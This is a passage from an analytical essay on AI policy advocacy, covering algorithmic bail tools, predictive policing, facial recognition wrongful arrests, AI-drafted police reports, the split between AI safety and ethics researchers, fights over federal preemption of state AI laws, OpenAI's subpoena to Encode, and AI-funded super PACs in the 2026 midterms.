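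Courts have also limited bail directly. Gerald Kowalczyk, who was homeless, spent six months in a California jail after prosecutors accused him of buying a $7 hamburger with a credit card he had found. His bail was $75,000. In April 2026 the state's supreme court ruled that his detention was unjustified, as Sharman reports in *California Supreme Court Limits Money Bail for Nonviolent Charges*. The court held that defendants like him have a presumption of release, and that judges should not normally set bail at an amount they cannot pay. The ruling requires some of the individual reasoning that critics of SB 10 wanted, though it is not about risk scores. Judges may resist it, since a 2022 study found that many had read a similar 2021 ruling as giving them more power to detain people.

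### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software estimates where crimes will happen or who will commit them. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, was the best-known product for predicting places. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) describes a trial that its developers helped run with the Los Angeles police. Officers received maps from the software on some days and from a crime analyst on others. Patrols that used the software's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while the analyst's maps had no significant effect. A later study of the same trial found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between software days and analyst days, though that comparison would miss any bias that the software and the analyst shared.

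Sankin and Mattu's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation for The Markup, was much less favourable. They checked 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018, and fewer than 100, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. That success rate is a poor reason to send officers to a neighbourhood, although any forecast for one small area and one police shift will usually be wrong. They did not test whether an analyst would have done better.

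The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing program, in April 2020. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign, had opposed it for years, but the police chief said the reason was money. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology company, took over parts of its business, so the closure did not end predictive policing.

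The EU's AI Act sets the clearest limit on predicting who will commit a crime. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because police may still use software to support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Systems that predict where crime will happen generally fall outside the ban too. Systems that combine profiling with other evidence about a person count as high-risk, and the duties on them do not apply until December 2027. The United States has no equivalent federal ban.

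### Facial recognition and wrongful arrests

When police search for a suspect's face, facial recognition software ranks the photographs in a database by how closely they resemble it. The closest match may be someone else, particularly if the culprit is not in the database. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of 10 million photographs would produce about ten false matches and at most a few correct ones. A match can therefore be a useful lead but is weak evidence on its own.

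The US standards agency NIST tested 189 facial recognition algorithms for a 2019 report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*. When comparing two photographs, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The gaps varied greatly between algorithms, and some of the most accurate had no detectable gap when searching a database. Better software can reduce the racial disparity, but an officer may still treat a lookalike as the culprit.

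In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that Fargo police relied on a false facial recognition match without corroborating evidence, McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. A Florida man has sued several law enforcement agencies over another arrest. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes that arrest as one of more than a dozen linked to the technology in recent years.

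Nobody can calculate the error rate from a dozen known cases, because police do not publish a national total of searches and someone who is wrongly arrested may never learn that software suggested their name. For the same reasons, nobody can say how many correct arrests followed a match.

Courts have begun to limit arrests based on AI. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented an allegedly fraudulent cheque there. The detective he sued must now defend the case, but Osorio has not yet won and the ruling does not bind other courts.

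His complaint says the police department already had a policy against using a match as proof of identity, but a written rule evidently does little if officers ignore it. A lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, depends largely on whether the police trained their officers properly (Burt, 2026, *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*).

Some states legally require police to have evidence besides a facial recognition match. Maryland has barred police since October 2024 from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. This would help someone like Osorio only if officers do more than show the matched photograph to a witness, who may pick the same lookalike.

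### Police reports drafted by AI

Generative AI has brought a problem that did not exist when Encode began. Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a first draft of a report. It appeals to departments with staff shortages, and Axon claims that it halves report-writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Jones (2026) found in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI for reports.

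*No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024) reports the best test of the time savings, a randomised trial with 85 officers in one police department. Across 755 reports, AI assistance made no significant difference to how long the officers took. The technology has improved since then and other departments may get better results, but police chiefs should ask Axon for equally careful evidence before they buy it.

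Accuracy matters more than speed in police reports, because prosecutors use them to decide on charges and judges may rely on them when setting bail. In Utah's bail trial, an officer's written account of the arrest was one of the few documents the judge saw. An AI-written draft in Utah claimed that an officer had turned into a frog, according to a commentary on Techdirt's *draft one* page. An officer would notice that error but might miss an invented threat or a softened description of force.

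The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has opposed AI-written police reports since 2024. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, adds that a company selling both report-writing software and other police equipment has a reason to make that equipment look good. It could train its AI to leave out mentions of a licence-plate reader or describe a device's performance favourably. Stanley does not claim to have found a company doing this.

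California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to disclose when AI helped to write a report. Departments must also keep the first draft and a record of the footage used to produce it. A defence lawyer can then compare the AI's draft with the officer's final report, and both with the footage. Utah also requires disclosure. These laws make errors easier to find, but public defenders with hundreds of cases may not have time to look for them.

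### Did the advocates' departure matter?

Judging by the dates, the advocates' departure probably did not allow these systems to spread. California began paying for pretrial tools in 2019 and extended the programme to every county in 2021, when Encode was still campaigning against biased algorithms. The courts wanted an alternative to cash bail, and the legislature funded one. If the tools now become less common, funding may again be the reason, since the Judicial Council warned in its 2026 report of cuts in coming years.

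The subject still has advocates. Public defenders and private lawyers challenge detention and wrongful arrests, and the ACLU campaigns against AI-written police reports. The Bail Project's *The False Promise of Bail* (2025) disputes the belief that people need a financial incentive to return to court. Most of these groups have more legal expertise or closer contact with defendants than Encode's students had.

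A few more lobbyists in Washington would not remove some of the limits on their work, because bail practices vary by county, many police departments buy their own software, and judges can ignore a score or interpret a ruling narrowly. Local volunteers might have done more by, for example, checking whether a county had published its latest bias test or asking a city council how often police ran facial recognition searches. Encode's chapters, some of which had campaigned on city surveillance, were well placed to do this. The effect of closing them is unknown because nobody has compared places that lost a chapter with similar places that never had one.

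## How have advocates and companies responded to one another?

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly work apart, but advocates on both subjects have repeatedly opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws, and Congress has not passed an override. This alliance has helped keep states free to pass laws on discrimination, though it does not seem to have led to any new ones. AI companies have fought some of these advocates and later cooperated with them.

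### How far apart are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the safety and ethics communities are by looking at who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 conference papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442. They classified authors as safety or ethics authors if their papers matched only that field's keywords, and as mixed otherwise.

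Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within either the safety or the ethics community. The share was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety author and 68.2% for those involving an ethics author. Both are lower than the overall share because a collaboration between the communities lowers both communities' percentages but is counted only once in the total. Out of 157 collaborations, for example, about 74 would be within safety, 57 within ethics and 26 between the two.

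These percentages fit a calculation with only two groups, yet 51% of the authors had used the vocabulary of both fields. Roytburg and Miller may have left these mixed authors out or assigned each of them to one side. Either way, readers can learn little about them from the 83.1% figure.

Roytburg and Miller also found that links between the safety and ethics communities depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors from one community to the other. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the authors' labels at random, so this is mostly a feature of co-authorship in general. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. Co-authorship data also don't capture researchers who read and cite the other field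 without joining it.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead looked at the contents of AI ethics and safety papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it discusses the other field's positions (engagement) and one for how far it combines ideas from both fields (integration). Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

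| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Coexistence: 72 papers (2.0%) |
| High engagement | Confrontation: 32 papers (0.9%) | Bridging: 59 papers (1.7%) |

Confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. Coexistence means pursuing separate agendas and acknowledging the other side mainly in words. Bridging means working on a shared problem while being open about disagreements.

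Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot show whether a lack of engagement was deliberate. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field, and someone writing about missed court dates may have no reason to discuss rogue AI. The 95.4% figure therefore measures silence about the other field rather than hostility toward it. Open confrontation was rare, at 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers.

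The scores are somewhat uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model was modest at first (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figures do not come from an independent check.

### The alliance against preemption

Lobbyists need allies, so they can't ignore the other field as easily as researchers, who can publish without engaging with it. Preemption was the main test of whether advocates could work together. It occurs when a federal law or action blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject.

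In 2025 a large budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senators voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language by November. By May 2026 Revanur was calling the latest attempt Encode's third fight over preemption.

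Revanur described her allies to 80,000 Hours as "strange bedfellows". Her colleague Adam Billen holds monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of them. Privacy and civil-rights groups also opposed preemption, though Revanur did not list them among these allies.

| Opponents of preemption | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation | To keep state laws on frontier AI until Congress passes something stronger |
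| Family-oriented conservatives | To stop companies from gambling with what makes people human |
| Mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths | Protection for children who use chatbots |
| Singers in Nashville and actors in Hollywood | Control over copies of their voices and likenesses |
| The Leadership Conference and EPIC | To keep state rules on discrimination and privacy |

Revanur's explanation is that people with different goals find it easier to oppose a common enemy than to support the same thing. A group needs only one reason to oppose a bill, but a coalition can support one only if every group accepts the whole text. Suppose four groups consider ten proposals, and each rejects two that the others accept. Each group supports eight proposals, but only two have the support of all four. The groups could still unite against a federal law that stopped states from adopting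 any of the ten.

Supporters of preemption had the harder task of agreeing on a replacement for the state laws. Revanur says that trade associations and the White House argued among themselves over how much to concede. A trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate relied on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is a poor measure of the real costs companies face when state rules differ.

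In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, the alliance is a case of coexistence. They note that this approach can help groups build broad coalitions and present a united front without settling their differences. They also warn that problems the two fields share can go unaddressed.

It is hard to say how much the alliance achieved. A vote of 99 to 1 is too lopsided to show which groups changed senators' minds, and Revanur is assessing her own organisation's work. Interviews with the senators' staff would be better evidence.

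### A divided threat in 2026

The Trump administration next tried to weaken state laws without Congress, beginning with the executive order of December 2025. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, responded that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power.

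Colorado had already replaced that act, but the FTC's theory could affect similar laws elsewhere. Civil-rights advocates warn in Brown (2026), *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, that federal policy could make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI.

Congress concentrated on frontier AI. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have required transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and set up independent bodies to check frontier models. It would also have restricted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced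 AI. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return".

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part into a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In return, the federal government could restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to an official summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

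The FRONTIER Act is a much smaller threat to anti-discrimination laws than the 2025 moratorium was. It would preserve laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and states' control over what they buy. Colorado could still make an employer explain why its software rejected someone, and California could still set conditions for the bail tools its courts use. A court could weaken these exceptions by reading "developer" broadly enough to include businesses that adapt the models they use.

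The original moratorium had threatened every member of the alliance. By the summer of 2026, the FTC's statement mainly threatened discrimination laws, while the FRONTIER Act mainly threatened frontier AI laws. The partners therefore had less reason to defend one another, though both threats were federal.

On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they were more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. A court or agency would still have to decide, for example, whether a state law that required faster incident reports but weaker audits was "more protective". CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office had quoted in July praising the bill.

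Revanur argues that state laws give advocates bargaining power, because opponents of preemption will negotiate only over a federal law stronger than the state laws. Trahan's revision is consistent with this argument, but it came 16 days after an election in which Democrats won the House, so the change in the balance of power may explain it just as well.

### OpenAI's subpoena to Encode

While Encode was fighting preemption in 2025, it was also in a dispute with OpenAI. Early that year, it filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. In late summer, with negotiations over SB 53 at a critical point, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home during dinner. OpenAI also served one at Encode's corporate address.

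Revanur told 80,000 Hours that it was unusual to serve an organisation's general counsel at home. Her team worried that OpenAI would obtain their texts and that conversations with legislators about SB 53 might leak. OpenAI had stopped formally opposing the bill, but Revanur believed, based on discussions in Sacramento, that the company was still lobbying against it. She said she was concerned about the "potential use of intimidation tactics".

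OpenAI called the subpoena routine litigation. Calvin's public account of the subpoena drew six million views, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published a detailed reply. OpenAI was concerned about collusion, presumably between Encode and Musk. Encode later said this concern was reasonable.

A company in a lawsuit can properly ask who is behind an outside group that files a brief against it. That would justify asking about any money from Musk, but it would not clearly justify a demand that could expose discussions of a state bill. Revanur's account suggests that the subpoena went further than the lawsuit required, but it is only one side's account and does not establish that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Whatever the motive, a small organisation had to spend time protecting its messages when it most needed to work on the bill.

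In a surprisingly gentle public statement, Encode said that OpenAI wanted to be "a force for good" and that people criticised the company disproportionately. Qureshi, the interviewer, thought this sounded like appeasement. Revanur replied that she would meet OpenAI's lobbyists whenever Encode worked on a state bill, and that she wanted to be able to cooperate with them later.

Some cooperation followed. By May 2026 OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois frontier bill, including outside audits of a kind it had opposed in California. Revanur thinks that employees had begun to notice and criticise the company's political work, that outside pressure had some effect, and that OpenAI's leaders could see their earlier strategy failing. She did not credit Encode alone. The change was limited, since OpenAI still asks Congress to override state laws in its federal proposal.

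### Super PACs in the midterms

People in the AI industry also paid for campaigns on both sides of the 2026 midterm elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
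| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. His defeat seems a limited victory for Leading the Future, the industry-funded network that opposed him, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores's supporters also outspent the network by nearly two to one, so the race is a poor example of industry money overwhelming critics.

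*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future was in trouble by October. The group had reported no new donations in the third quarter. It even spent $200,000 supporting a cosponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after employees complained, which supports Revanur's view that dissent inside the company mattered. Hashim and Irwin are not neutral observers, because their publication's reporting apparently contributed to the backlash.

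AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The most they spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million, which came from two groups linked to Leading the Future and went to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

Not all the results reflect voters' views on AI regulation. Most of the Republicans backed by either network in close races lost, so the national swing to the Democrats explains part of the outcome. Molly White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But cryptocurrency groups supplied $170 million of the combined spending, according to her later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, so that record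 mostly reflects the candidates they chose to back.

Voters were clearest about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also describes opposition to data centres as a factor in Democratic victories. This anger probably helped candidates who favoured regulation, but it had little to do with the risk of extinction from AI or biased risk scores in criminal justice.

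Anthropic's political activity did not fit a simple division between companies and advocates. In October Public First, which had received money from Anthropic, gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting the election of Scott Wiener, who sponsored the state safety law SB 53. Anthropic's draft federal law, which leaked the same month, would have overridden such state laws.

### What did each partner gain?

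Children's advocates probably gained the most. States passed many laws on companion chatbots, and both Trump's executive order and the FRONTIER Act make exceptions for child safety. Advocates focused on frontier risk kept the laws in California and New York, added one in Illinois, and may now get a federal law that allows stronger ones. Singers and actors kept whatever protection their states had given them. OpenAI improved its relationship with one of its more effective critics.

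Civil-rights groups also benefited when the ten-year moratorium failed. It could have blocked Colorado's new act and the Illinois rule on discrimination by employers before either had much effect. By helping to defeat it, advocates for frontier AI laws and children's safety also preserved states' power to pass laws on discrimination. But the alliance could not make states use that power, and Colorado's own legislators removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

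No joint campaign appears to have produced a new legal protection against discrimination. The frontier laws that Encode helped pass contain none. The 2023 licensing proposal and the civil-rights letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation signed in 2026 both asked for such protections, but neither has led to a law.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is trying to get its members to agree on more than opposing a bill. It has over 50 member organisations, and its steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute and Omidyar, Encode's main funder in 2023. The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its five programmes cover policy, technical design, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, public messaging, and markets. Any of them could address fairness, but none is specifically about discrimination or courts.

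Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar pattern in research. In the three rarer categories, 42% to 50% of papers dealt with discrimination, exclusion or toxic content as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. Yet only 18% to 25% dealt with ways to make systems fairer, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. These differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that people who engage with the other side may find it easier to name discrimination as a problem than to work on a remedy.

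### The least that everyone can accept

Qureshi asked Revanur whether such a varied coalition would settle for its lowest common denominator. Revanur agreed that the concern was fair but said Encode keeps clear internal limits on what it will support, such as Calvin's free-speech test for child-safety bills. She added that allies who trust Encode are willing to discuss a disputed line instead of rejecting the whole bill.

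These safeguards are better at blocking bad provisions than at adding neglected ones. Calvin can object to a clause that restricts speech, but he won't see a clause about bail scores unless a partner proposes one. Trust might help if Encode used it to persuade conservative allies to accept protections against racial bias, but Revanur did not describe any attempt to do so.

A weak first agreement can still lead to a stronger one. Qureshi suggested that SB 53 might have set a low standard by leaving out audits, and Revanur pointed to Illinois, whose legislators had just voted to require them. She thinks states find it easier to act once another governor has signed a law and received credit for it. Illinois is an encouraging example but not much evidence of a trend, and Colorado went from a stronger law on discrimination to a weaker one.

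Trahan's revised bill could be a harder test of the alliance. If the final text protects strong state laws on frontier AI, Encode may get much of what it wants from Congress while the FTC continues to challenge laws on discrimination. Encode would then have to decide whether to keep opposing preemption even though its own laws were no longer the main ones at risk.
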